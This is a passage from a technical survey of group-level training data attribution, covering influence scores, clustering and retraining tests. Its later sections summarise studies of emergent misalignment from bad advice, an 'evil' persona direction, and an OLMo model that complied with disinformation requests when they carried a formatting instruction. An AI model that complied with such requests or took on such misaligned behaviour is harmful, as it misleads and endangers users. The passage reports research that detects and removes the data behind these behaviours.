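Forum posts have the largest total influence on arithmetic, but the average textbook document has nearly seven times the influence of the average forum post. The total is the right number for deciding whether to drop a whole source. The per-document average is a better guide to which kind of document to collect more of, at least for small additions. When rows are merged, their totals can be added, but the new average has to be recomputed from the combined total and document count. Textbooks and forum posts together have a total of +0.50 on arithmetic over 11,000 documents, or +0.045 per 1,000, which is far from the midpoint of their separate averages, 0.20 and 0.03.

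The weights used to merge the columns can reverse the order of the sources. If the two behaviours have equal weight, news comes first (+0.20), then textbooks (+0.15) and forum posts (+0.05). If the test set has nine arithmetic questions for every factual one, forum posts come first (+0.25), then textbooks (+0.19) and news (+0.04). A ranking by influence on overall test loss therefore depends on the mix of questions in the test set, which may be arbitrary.

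Averages within a column can mislead too. News might score 0.00 on arithmetic because it is irrelevant, or because it helps with percentages by 0.10 and harms long division by as much. Its +0.40 on facts could be a rise of 0.40 on each of 100 questions, or a rise of 8 on five of them and nothing on the other 95. Publishing the share of queries that each source helps, next to the average, would tell these cases apart. (Opposed examples inside a group can cancel in the same way.)

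Some behaviours are not averages over test cases. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of fairness, which doesn't split into contributions from separate test cases, and allows a column to be any number computed from the model's parameters. A gradient-based score still needs a target that changes smoothly. Accuracy changes in jumps, so in practice the loss or another smooth measure has to replace it.

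### Averages, ranks and votes

Suppose we want to find harmful training examples, using five queries. Removing example A lowers the loss by 0.1 on four queries and raises it by 1.0 on the fifth. Removing example B raises the loss by 0.1 on those four and lowers it by 1.0 on the fifth. The average change in loss is +0.12 for A and −0.12 for B, so B looks harmful and A looks helpful. But if each query casts one vote for the more harmful example, A gets four votes and B gets one.

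Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested two such alternatives on language models. In one, every query ranks the training examples and the ranks are summed. In the other, every query gives k votes to the lowest-scoring example, k − 1 to the next, and so on down to zero. Each query casts a separate set of votes for each layer of the network, because scores from different layers can also cancel out or outweigh one another. They added noise to the training data for eight language tasks, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest scores, and retrained.

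On Mistral 7B, voting generally gave higher accuracy than averaging for two influence methods, including TracIn, which compares gradients at saved points of training and leaves out the Hessian. For a third method, based on the angle between gradients, voting lowered accuracy. On a smaller Llama model, no method with averaged scores beat removing examples at random. Both alternatives to averaging also skip the queries that the model gets wrong, which may account for part of the gain.

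Votes are better for finding bad data than for filling a table of effects, because a vote count doesn't predict how much the loss will change. Averages are the natural entries for the table, and votes help check whether a few queries produced them.

### A table for speech disorders

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a real table of this kind in *Towards Dys-XAI*. Their classifier takes a recording and grades the speaker's dysarthria, a disorder of speech control, as absent (typical speech), mild, moderate or severe. The data are 17,587 recordings of 15 speakers. Wu and colleagues computed a TracIn score for each pair of a training and a test recording, then averaged the scores for each combination of training grade and test grade. This gave a four-by-four table of per-example averages.

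Averaging the entries again by how far apart the two grades are gives a simple pattern. The units are arbitrary, and positive scores mean support:

| Distance between training and test grade | Average influence |
|---|---|
| Same grade | 13,427 |
| One step | 1,028 |
| Two steps | −642 |
| Three steps | −2,561 |

In the full table, typical test recordings get support only from typical training recordings, and the strongest opposition comes from mild cases (−4,261), the nearest grade. But moderate test recordings get support from both mild (5,400) and severe (2,031) training recordings. From this pattern, which no single prediction could have shown, Wu and colleagues conclude that the classifier first separates typical from disordered speech and then grades the disorder.

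They also checked the scores by retraining. For each grade, they removed the 20% of training recordings with the highest average influence on it. Accuracy on moderate cases fell from 36.8% to 0.3%, and on severe cases from 72.3% to 43.1%, while removing random recordings changed accuracy by less than two points. These drops are weaker evidence than they look, because a grade's own recordings have the highest average influence on it. The removal may therefore have taken out most of the examples of that grade, and a classifier trained on hardly any moderate examples will rarely predict "moderate". The test also didn't remove a whole grade, which would be necessary to check a row of the table.

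Wu and colleagues looked at the top training recordings for several severe test cases and found nearly the same few files each time, several of them silent. The files seem to come from severe speakers, so the classifier may have learned to associate silence with severity. The averages don't show that the same files recur or that some are silent, because the table simply counts them as support from severe speech.

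The choice of target also affects what the scores explain. The largest entry that Wu and colleagues report is the influence of mild recordings on mild test cases (22,915), yet the classifier gets only 5.5% of mild cases right. Because the scores explain the loss on the correct grade, for mild speech they show which data push the classifier towards an answer it almost never gives. They do little to explain why it gives the answers it does.

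### Four ways to form groups

The simplest way to group training examples is by source, such as a publisher, hospital or website. Each row then corresponds to an action someone could take, such as ending a licence or paying a contributor. But examples grouped by source can differ in content. If the forum posts above came from a medical forum with a total of +0.30 on facts and a gossip forum with −0.50, the combined entry of −0.20 would not accurately describe either forum.

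Examples can also be grouped by a shared attribute, such as language, date, topic or label. Someone has to think of the attribute beforehand, and must either have recorded it or be able to detect it. Attributes also overlap. A French message about loans belongs in both the row for French and the row for finance, so the rows no longer add up to the total for the whole data set.

Clustering can form groups without labels. K-means, a standard algorithm, places K centres among the data points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps. It can run on the model's internal representations, which groups examples with similar representations, or on gradients, which groups examples that change the parameters in similar directions during training.

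The two differ in a way that a short formula makes clear. For the last layer of a classifier, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, show that the dot product of two examples' gradients is

(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) · xᵀx′

Here x is an example's representation, p lists the predicted probabilities of the classes, and y has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. With two classes, the first factor is positive if the labels match and negative if they differ, so labels have the same effect as in Heo and colleagues' interaction term. Clustering by representation would put two similar photographs together whatever their labels, but clustering by gradient would separate them if one had the label "dog" and the other "fish". Gradients are therefore better for separating wrongly labelled examples from correctly labelled ones, while representations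 better show what the data are about.

### Clustering the test cases

Wang and colleagues used their method on the columns of the table to find groups of test cases that a model gets wrong for the same reason. They describe each test case by its influence vector, which lists every training example's influence on it. They treat two errors as having the same cause if their influence vectors are close.

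With a million training examples, such a vector has a million entries, which makes clustering slow. Wang and colleagues therefore approximate H⁻¹ as a product of two thin matrices and multiply each gradient by one of them. This gives a short vector μ, called an influence embedding, and the influence of a training example on a test case is the dot product of their two embeddings. They prove that test cases with similar embeddings also have similar influence vectors, so k-means can run on the embeddings instead.

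A user who doesn't know how many clusters to ask for can instead set a rule, such as accuracy below 50% and at least 100 members. The algorithm keeps splitting clusters until it finds some that meet the rule or the clusters get too small. Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on two benchmarks for finding groups of errors.

Because training examples have embeddings too, the same vectors can fill in the whole table. If μ̄_S is the average embedding of a training group and μ̄_Q that of a set of queries, the entry is

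|S| · μ̄_Sᵀ μ̄_Q

divided by n, since Wang and colleagues average the training loss instead of summing it. One vector per row and one per column are enough. The formula also makes plain what averaging discards, which is everything about how the members of a group or the queries in a column differ from their mean.

### Do the methods find the same groups?

Fouilhé's internship project tried to find what the report calls functioning groups, sets of training examples that had a similar effect on training. The method starts from one example and keeps adding the example with the highest influence on the group so far. On artificial points in two dimensions, it added every point in one cluster before adding any from the next. On CIFAR-10, the groups varied with the model and its initialization, and the weakest model gave the groups that looked most coherent to a person. For a car image with known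 near-duplicates in the data, the nearest images by representation included the duplicates, but the influence groups did not.

The last result probably occurs because the method favors examples with high scores, and near-duplicates that the model fits well tend to have low scores. Clustering by gradient should work better, since near-duplicates with the same label have nearly the same gradient, but Fouilhé did not test this.

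These notions of similarity can disagree in language models. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve ways of scoring training documents on 35 fine-tuned models, using 1,000 documents for each. Some methods used gradients, some the model's internal states, some a separate text-embedding model, and some shared words. Rankings from gradients and rankings from text embeddings had almost no correlation. The four types of method also agreed poorly on the similarities between documents, which a clustering algorithm uses to form groups. The pattern held across models from three families.

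Schoenegger and Roth inspected 60 pairs of neighbourhoods, each made up of the five documents most similar to a given one, but did not compare clusters directly. Word-based neighbours often shared only a prompt template. Neighbours found by gradient or text embedding tended to share a way of answering, such as breaking a problem into steps. Some neighbourhoods put refusals of unsafe requests next to statements of the model's knowledge cutoff, although the topics are unrelated. Such a group might be a real unit of behaviour, but sorting documents by topic would not have revealed it.

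### Scoring whole groups at once

Group influence as described so far requires a gradient for every training example, even if only the totals matter. Ley and colleagues point out that the gradient of a sum of losses is the sum of the gradients, so one pass over a batch gives the total for a whole group. The calculation then grows with the number of groups instead of the number of examples, as long as each group fits into one batch. For ordinary influence functions, the answer is the same as before. (Their scores subtract the value after removal from the value before, so the sign is the reverse of the one used here.)

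The experiments compared four ways to form groups: at random, by raw features, by the model's representations, and by gradients at the layer before the output. The test was to remove the highest-scoring 20% of the training data, retrain, and measure how far accuracy fell. Gradient clusters did best throughout, and on MNIST they did nearly as well as scoring every example separately. The highest-scoring random groups of 64 contained about as many harmful examples as helpful ones, whereas the highest-scoring gradient cluster of that size contained only helpful ones.

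A second test measured how well low scores pick out wrong labels. A result of 0.5 is no better than checking the data in random order. The table shows four of the combinations, each with the running time in seconds:

| Data and method | Single examples | Groups of 64 | Groups of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TracIn | 0.700 (558 s) | 0.705 (32 s) | 0.707 (24 s) |
| MNIST, TracIn | 0.637 (208 s) | 0.642 (8 s) | 0.529 (6 s) |
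| QNLI (text), Fisher approximation | 0.667 (2,207 s) | 0.605 (145 s) | 0.508 (135 s) |
| HELOC (credit records), LiSSA | 0.650 (18.5 s) | 0.621 (9.8 s) | 0.620 (9.7 s) |

Groups of 64 cut the time by a factor of 15 to 25 in the first three rows and lost little accuracy in two of them. The speedup was small for LiSSA, which spends most of its time on the Hessian. Groups of 256 were sometimes useless. Large groups may reduce the accuracy of the Fisher approximation in two ways, because it estimates curvature from the gradients themselves. Ley and colleagues also replace the single gradients in that estimate with group totals, in which opposed gradients cancel.

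Groups looked much better than single examples for choosing the least important data to discard. With 75% of MNIST removed using TracIn scores, accuracy was 96.1% for groups of 1,024 and 85.8% for single examples. On QNLI the figures were 83.3% and 46.4%. Single examples are a weak baseline on QNLI, however, because 46.4% is below the 50% expected from guessing, and the comparison doesn't include random removal. Large groups may have done better partly because they left more varied data.

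### Labelling rules and crowdworkers

Koh and colleagues studied two data sets whose groups arose naturally. In the first, the task was to decide whether a sentence describes a chemical as causing a disease. The labels came from 28 automatic rules, called labelling functions. Each rule could assign only one label, either "yes" or "no", and otherwise abstained. Grouping the sentences by rule would have made the groups overlap, because several rules could label the same sentence. Koh and colleagues avoided this by making k copies of a sentence that k rules had labelled, assigning each copy to one rule and giving it a weight of 1/k.

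They computed each rule's total influence on the test loss, then retrained the model without each rule in turn. The predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 1. The size of a rule's influence correlated with its coverage (the share of sentences it labels) but not with its precision (the share of its labels that are correct), even when they analyzed the "yes" and "no" rules separately.

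Accurate labels may still matter. A rule with high coverage supplies many examples with the same answer, so removing them changes the balance between "yes" and "no" in the training data. Without a large "yes" rule, the model does worse on true "yes" cases and better on true "no" cases. Koh and colleagues think this explains at least part of the result, but they don't present it as causal. Total influence also adds up more terms when a rule labels more sentences, so average influence per label might have a different relation to precision.

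In this case, every "yes" rule helped on one half of the test set and hurt on the other. In a single column for overall loss, these effects would largely cancel, so a rule that strongly shifts the model's predictions could look unimportant.

The second data set was MultiNLI, for which 380 crowdworkers wrote sentences that agree with a given sentence, contradict it or do neither. Here the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.77 to 0.86. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence. The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 examples, about 9% of the data and over thirty times the average.

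The paper contradicts itself on whether that worker helped. It reports that the worker had a negative influence on test loss, which by its own sign convention means the worker's examples did harm. The appendix also describes the worker as lowering performance on many genres. But the main text reports that performance got worse when Koh and colleagues removed the examples and retrained. Unless "performance" means something other than the loss there, one of these statements has the wrong sign. The contradiction doesn't affect the finding about the number of examples.

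Splitting the test set by genre revealed a pattern hidden in the overall loss. Most workers' examples either helped on fiction, face-to-face conversation and one other genre while hurting on travel writing, government documents, letters and two others, or did the reverse. The number of examples a worker wrote for a genre did not predict their effect on it. The opposite effects on the two groups of genres suggest that each worker's data mainly moved the model one way or the other along a single direction. However, the model was very simple, with 50.4% accuracy on a task with three possible answers, so a stronger model might not show this split.

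### Groups behind the behaviour of language models

A language model's training data rarely come in groups that match what the model can do. Earlier researchers therefore often listed the documents with the highest scores for a query and looked for what these had in common. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues did this for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and found documents that support a fact among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. Sindlinger and colleagues object that such studies never establish which documents the model learned from, so a low figure could mean that the scores were bad or that the researchers guessed the wrong source.

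Their own test builds the groups in advance. It has three steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and split the training text into sentences that have it and sentences that don't.
2. Train one model on everything and another without the sentences that have the property. Keep only the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. Compute influence scores for the first model and check whether sentences with the property score higher.

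The queries are pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Each training sentence's score is its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one, which cancels most of what the two versions have in common. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens and compared three influence methods, scoring about five million sentences each time.

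On average, sentences with the property nearly always scored higher than the rest. The exceptions were reflexives (words such as "himself") with two of the methods, and negative polarity items (words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation) with one. Lists of the ten top sentences were much less reliable:

| Property | Highest share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (quantifiers after "there") | 86% |
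| Word order in questions; negative polarity items | 51% |
| Reflexives | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on mixed public-domain text | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

A plain keyword search was right every time on reflexives, better than any influence method. It did as well as the best influence method on word order in questions. It did worse on the rest.

Many of the other sentences in the top ten were loosely relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, might help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 19% of the top sentences mentioned both entities, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned only one. Some were fragments, like a place name and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to scaling gradients to equal length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

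Averages over a group were right more often than lists of top examples, which is encouraging for tables of groups. But an average measures influence per sentence. If 1% of the sentences have the property and their average score is ten times that of the others, the others still have about ten times as much influence in total. The test also used only one training run for each setting. Measuring whether removing a group changes a behaviour requires retraining, which the next section covers.

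### How much depends on the grouping

When scores are additive, regrouping the examples only changes how the same numbers are summed. This can change how a table reads, as with the two forums, but it adds no information beyond the individual scores. True effects don't add up this way, because the effect of removing some examples depends on which others remain in the data.

Suppose that the thousand copies of a rule come from two sources, 500 from each. Removing either source barely changes θ, since the other still teaches the rule, but removing both removes the rule. A table of true effects with one row per source would suggest that the rule barely depends on the data, while a row for all thousand copies would show that it depends on the data entirely. Group influence predicts almost no change in either case, so it misses the dependence under both groupings. Small entries for every group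 are therefore weak evidence that a behaviour has no source in the training data, since several groups may each be enough to teach it.

Choosing groups by their influence scores raises a different problem, because the groups' reported influence will always show a contrast. Even if every score were noise with a standard deviation of 1, sorting the examples by score and splitting the list in half would give two groups with averages of about +0.8 and −0.8. Groups based on origin or a recorded attribute avoid this problem unless someone tried dozens of attributes and kept the most striking one. For clusters, a fair check is to form the groups with one trained model and compute their influence with another, trained from a different seed. Fouilhé's results on CIFAR-10 suggest that many clusters would fail this check.

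## Tracing a behaviour to the training data behind it

Developers often want to find the data behind a particular behaviour so that they can correct it. According to *Where do LLM values come from*, Anthropic found that certain data sets had caused its model Claude to repeat, as if it were real, information from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI. The usual way to search is to score every training example for its influence on the behaviour and take those at the top of the ranking. Below, the most influential examples are those whose removal should weaken the behaviour most. (If f measures the behaviour, they have the most negative scores.)

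### Three claims and their tests

Someone who says that a group of examples is behind a behaviour may mean that the group resembles the behaviour, that removing the group weakens it, or that training on the group alone produces it. Each claim needs a different test:

| Claim | Test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The group resembles the behaviour | Read the examples, or rate them with a classifier | Other training examples |
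| Removing the group weakens the behaviour | Retrain without the group | Retrain without a random group of the same size |
| Training on the group alone produces the behaviour | Train the starting model on nothing else | Train it on a random group of the same size |

Any of these can be true without the others. When two sources teach the same rule, as in the earlier example of a thousand copies, either is enough to produce the rule, so removing one barely weakens it. When two documents are complementary, removing either one makes the model fail, though neither is enough by itself. An influence score is a prediction of the effect of removal, and confirming it requires retraining.

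The random groups are necessary because removing any data can change a model's behaviour, since the model then sees fewer examples and usually trains for fewer steps. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee removed a random half of the data in a test with a known source of harmful behaviour, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 18.7% to 13.9%.

Removing data at random can also strengthen a behaviour. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on a full data set raised its score on a misalignment test by 0.13, while fine-tuning it on a random half raised the score by 0.21. If a filter discarded half of the data and the score rose by 0.15, the filter would look harmful compared with the full data and helpful compared with the random half. Only the second comparison shows whether the filter chose the right examples.

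### Bad career advice

Emergent misalignment is the spread of harmful behaviour from a narrow topic to unrelated ones. For example, a language model fine-tuned on insecure code may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) investigated whether all the harmful training examples contribute equally to this spread.

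The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. One example tells a would-be digital marketer to avoid all courses and post at random on social media. They then asked the model 44 general questions, ten times each, and had another language model score every answer from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values. They counted answers that scored below 3 as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of the answers were aligned, and afterwards about 45% were misaligned.

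To compute influence on this behaviour, they compared the answers to each question with one another. They gave an answer's gradient more weight the further its score was from the average for that question, with opposite signs for scores above and below the average. This cancels whatever good and bad answers have in common, such as being in English. They approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC, though a method that needs less compute, comparing the angles between gradients, did almost as well.

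They removed 20% of the training data in several ways and retrained, using 12 combinations of starting point and data order each time:

| Data removed | Misaligned answers (approximate) |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | 45% |
| Most influential 20% | 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% rated most harmful | no significant change |
| 20% rated least harmful | 47% |

The harmfulness ratings came from WildGuard, a classifier that detects unsafe requests and answers. It labelled all the advice unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by WildGuard's confidence.

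Removing random examples had almost no effect, so the fall to 40% shows that the most influential fifth matters more than an average fifth. But the other four fifths still produced most of the misalignment. The least influential examples are bad advice too, yet they seem to lower the misalignment rate when the model trains on them with the rest. Shorter training does not explain these results, because repeating some of the remaining examples to restore the number of steps made almost no difference.

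Training on small subsets had much larger effects. A random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than the full set. The misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% Paulo and colleagues chose. A single pass through 1% of the data did little, but that is only 59 examples, enough for four updates. When they repeated the 1% subsets to match the number of updates in a full run, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment and the least influential 1% produced hardly any.

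The two kinds of test therefore give very different impressions of the same data. Removing the top 20% lowers the behaviour by only five of its 45 points, yet training on a twentieth of that group alone can produce most of the behaviour. We would expect both results if the behaviour were overdetermined.

To check the scores in the middle of the ranking as well as at its ends, Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by influence, divided them into ten equal bins and trained a separate set of models on each bin. Misalignment rose with influence across the whole range, though not at every step. Compared with a random 10% of the data, the bottom bin produced about 20 points less misalignment and the top bin about 20 points more. Misalignment also rose across bins ranked by WildGuard, but usually less steeply.

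WildGuard's main strength is telling bad advice from good. In a half-and-half mixture, it ranked a random piece of bad advice above a random piece of good advice 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. Although WildGuard removed more bad advice, removing the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered misalignment slightly more, because the bad advice among them did more damage.

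Paulo and colleagues could not determine what makes an example influential. They had a language model rate the advice for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the person asking. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence, but selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting by influence did. Some of the least influential examples are merely unhelpful, such as one that recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Influence may partly reflect how well an example teaches the narrow task, since training on only the least influential 20% also reduced bad career advice, from about 95% of answers to just under 80%.

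The ranking also depends on the model. The researchers fine-tuned eleven models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families, and all became misaligned, but different examples mattered most in different models. For advice about cars, most rank correlations between two models' scores were between 0.3 and 0.6, and for careers and education some were negative. Two runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so training noise explains only part of the disagreement. Filtering OLMo's data by other models' scores generally changed misalignment less than filtering by OLMo's own scores. Scores from a model in the same family were not reliably better than those from another family.

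The researchers computed influence with the same questions they used to measure misalignment, which may be a weakness. This is less of a concern because scores computed from only half of the questions gave similar results on the full set. The researchers also note that their method cannot detect interactions between examples.

### Influence on a concept

A score based on one test answer can reflect its incidental wording as much as the behaviour of interest. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the test answer's loss with a measure of how strongly a concept is active inside the model. As a network processes a text x, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations, a(x). Researchers have found directions in this space that correspond to traits, such as an "evil" persona. If v is such a direction, the target function is

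f = vᵀa(x)

and the predicted effect of removing training example j is, as before,

∇fᵀ H⁻¹ gⱼ

Only the target has changed, so the scores still add up over a group. A negative score means the example strengthens the concept, because f would fall without it.

The same formula leads to much cheaper methods. Replacing H⁻¹ with the identity matrix removes the curvature. Ignoring how the parameters connect the activations of different texts then leaves vᵀ∇ₐℓⱼ, where ∇ₐℓⱼ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to its activations. Training moves the activations against this gradient, roughly from those for the model's own answer towards those for the answer in the training data. With the sign reversed, so that a high score means that the example strengthens the concept, the score becomes

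vᵀ[a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

This is the projection difference. Dropping the second term gives the vector filter, which doesn't require the model to generate any answers. But the vector filter can give a high score to an example that would change the model little, because the model would already have given nearly the same answer. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter, excluding the time to approximate the Hessian.

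Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four data sets. Half of each set was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. A language model rated how evil each fine-tuned model's answers were, from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-ranked examples lowered the rating, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four sets. The methods that needed less compute were competitive where the training data resembled the evaluation questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed on the mathematical mistakes, which do not resemble evil behaviour.

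They also trained models on only the top 10–20% of examples, which often made the models far more evil than training on the full mixture did. With insecure code, the rating was near 1 after training on the full mixture and about ten times as high after training on the subset.

Kowal and colleagues grouped examples with a sparse autoencoder to see what the influential data had in common. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into features, many of which people can interpret. They added up the influence of the examples that activated each feature. For one answer about revenge, ordinary influence functions ranked features such as legal terms, tax relief and food highest. Concept Influence instead ranked slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories and crime highest, and most of that influence came from the harmful half of the data.

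The top feature's score was nearly 2,000 times as high with Concept Influence, but that ratio means little because one score predicts a change in an activation and the other a change in a loss. The retraining test is better evidence. It removed whole features' worth of data in order of influence, and the ranking from Concept Influence reduced evil more, especially when between 25% and 80% of the examples were removed.

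In a test on ordinary data, a Qwen2 model was fine-tuned on conversations written by volunteers, of which 2–3% were toxic. Training on all the conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score but an evil rating of 0.8. Training on less data may itself have kept the rating down, so a comparison with a random 5% would be needed to show how much the filter contributed.

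### A harmful behaviour in preference data

In these experiments, the researchers knew that their data contained harmful examples. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Xiao and Aranguri, instead traces a behaviour that nobody had planted. They studied OLMo 2 7B, whose developer, Ai2, also released versions of the model saved between training stages. This let them compare the model's behaviour before and after a single stage.

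The behaviour appeared during preference training. Each training item has a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected answer, and the model learns to favour the accepted one. Before this stage, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but it complied 95% of the time when the request included a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

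Their method has four steps:

1. Find prompts that the model refused before preference training and complied with afterwards. Xiao and Aranguri used 150.
2. Feed both answers to the earlier model and subtract the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer. Average the differences to get a direction, called a probe.
3. For each item in the preference data, subtract the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one.
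4. Rank the items by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe.

This measures how closely each item resembles the behaviour. In each of the five highest-scoring items, the accepted answer complies with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refuses. Adding the probe to the earlier model's activations made the model comply with harmful requests, but only when they included a formatting instruction, so the probe's direction corresponds to that specific behaviour.

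Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 items that the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the 378,000, and repeated the preference training. The rate of harmful answers on 120 held-out prompts fell by 63%. Removing items ranked by a language-model judge or by gradients reduced the rate by less, and scoring the data with these methods cost at least ten times as much. The probe was not always the best method when they removed fewer items, and at the smallest size they tested, the judge and the gradients both worked better.

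They also tried swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the top items instead of removing them. This reduced the behaviour by 78% but slightly lowered mathematical ability. They suggest that many of these items were originally mislabelled. But training on swapped items teaches the model to refuse, so swapping could reduce harmful answers even if the behaviour came from elsewhere in the data. Removal therefore gives better evidence of where the behaviour came from, though swapping may be a better way to correct it.

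The answers came from 20 language models, so Xiao and Aranguri could also group the data by source. For each model, they calculated what share of its accepted answers ranked among the top 3,000 items. They then dropped every item with an answer from any of the four models with the highest shares. This reduced the behaviour by 84%, but the figure is hard to compare with the others because dropping four models would remove about 37% of the items if all 20 had contributed equally. The right control would be to drop four models at random. Different ways of ranking the data also gave different sets of four models.

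All of this assumes that someone has already noticed the behaviour. To discover behaviours, Xiao and Aranguri calculated how the model's answers to random test prompts had changed during preference training, and compared each change with random items from the preference data. They put the similarities in a table and rearranged its rows and columns so that similar ones were next to each other. Blocks in the table corresponded to changes such as different formatting, longer greetings and more compliance with harmful requests.

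Compliance appeared in two blocks, one where the preference data favoured harmful answers and one where it favoured refusals. The items in the second block should have taught the model the opposite of what it learned. A total for all the data on harmful requests would have combined these opposing items. Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that this method alone would have found the role of the formatting instruction. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports that two other public preference data sets also made other models less resistant to some harmful requests.

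### Behaviours that filtering did not remove

Rosser and Lee (2026) expected similar success with more ordinary behaviours and mostly failed. They started from a version of OLMo 3 7B that had finished pretraining and mid-training, an intermediate stage with a lot of mathematics, code and reasoning. They then fine-tuned it on 25,000 documents, about 1% of the data that turns OLMo 3 into an assistant. They chose seven behaviours that became more common:

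- bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- mentioning ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- politically liberal answers
- answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, they ranked the documents with EK-FAC, a probe, a comparison of activations and a language-model judge. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of random documents. Except for refusal, targeted removal generally did no better than random removal. The probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but the model retrained without its top-ranked documents had barely learned to be an assistant and scored low on the other behaviours too.

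Only about 50 of the documents (0.2%) contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings", so removing 2,500 documents should have been more than enough to catch them. Yet the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. In another test, Rosser and Lee deleted the asterisks that mark bold text from the training data, and the share of answers with bold text didn't fall. This result needs replication, but if it holds, resemblance to a behaviour is a poor guide to the training data behind it, even when a simple text search can find the behaviour.

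Training models on coding problems alone also made every behaviour except refusal more common, although bold text and the validation of feelings increased less than with the full data. Political opinions and ethical debate became more common even though coding problems don't resemble them.

Refusal passed both retraining tests. Removing the documents that the judge or the probe ranked highest made refusal less common, and adding the top 25% of documents to the coding problems brought it back. Adding a random 25% instead would show how much its return depended on the choice of documents, since a random sample would also contain some refusals.

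A possible objection is that the rankings were simply bad. To check, Rosser and Lee planted a source by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They used each method to choose 6,000 documents to remove:

| Method | Financial advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
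| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0.0% |
| True labels | 100% | 0.0% |

The judge, the probe and the activation method clearly beat random removal. EK-FAC barely did, although it removed slightly more of the bad advice than the activation method. Unless training noise explains the difference, some of the advice did more harm than the rest, as Paulo and colleagues found. But EK-FAC worked well in their experiments, so its weak result here may depend on how Rosser and Lee set it up.

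Tracing a behaviour to a planted source is also easier than tracing it to a source in real data. Half of this mixture came from one harmful data set, and a judge can recognise risky financial advice by reading it. *The model organism lottery* similarly warns that, in interpretability research, behaviours that researchers plant in a separate round of fine-tuning may be unrealistically easy to detect.

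The judge may have been less suitable for the other behaviours because of its instructions, which were to look for signs such as deference and a failure to push back, and to score most ordinary answers zero. A coding answer full of bold text might therefore have scored zero for bold formatting. This could explain some of the judge's failures, but not the probe's failures or why deleting the asterisks didn't reduce bold text.

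### Diffuse teaching or elicitation

Rosser and Lee propose two explanations. Under diffuse teaching, fine-tuning teaches the behaviours, but each document contributes only a little, so no small group is responsible. Under elicitation, earlier training has already taught the model to play an assistant with these habits, and fine-tuning only makes it do so more consistently. Both explain why removing 10% or 25% of the documents does little. They differ on where the behaviours came from, and so on which data a developer would need to change.

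The evidence for elicitation comes mainly from the mid-trained model. It gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% for the fine-tuned model, so some of the differences in behaviour could reflect how often each model stayed on task. When Rosser and Lee counted only usable answers, or started the model's reasoning with the word "Okay", the mid-trained model's behaviour moved closer to the fine-tuned model's. The gap closed completely for some behaviours, but a clear gap remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings.

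They also took answers from the official fine-tuned OLMo 3, cut them off just before a behaviour appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue them. The mid-trained model showed most of the behaviours, but not refusal or the validation of feelings, which suggests that fine-tuning taught those two. The model could plausibly have learned the others in mid-training, since the mid-training data already included a collection from which Ai2 adapted some of the fine-tuning data.

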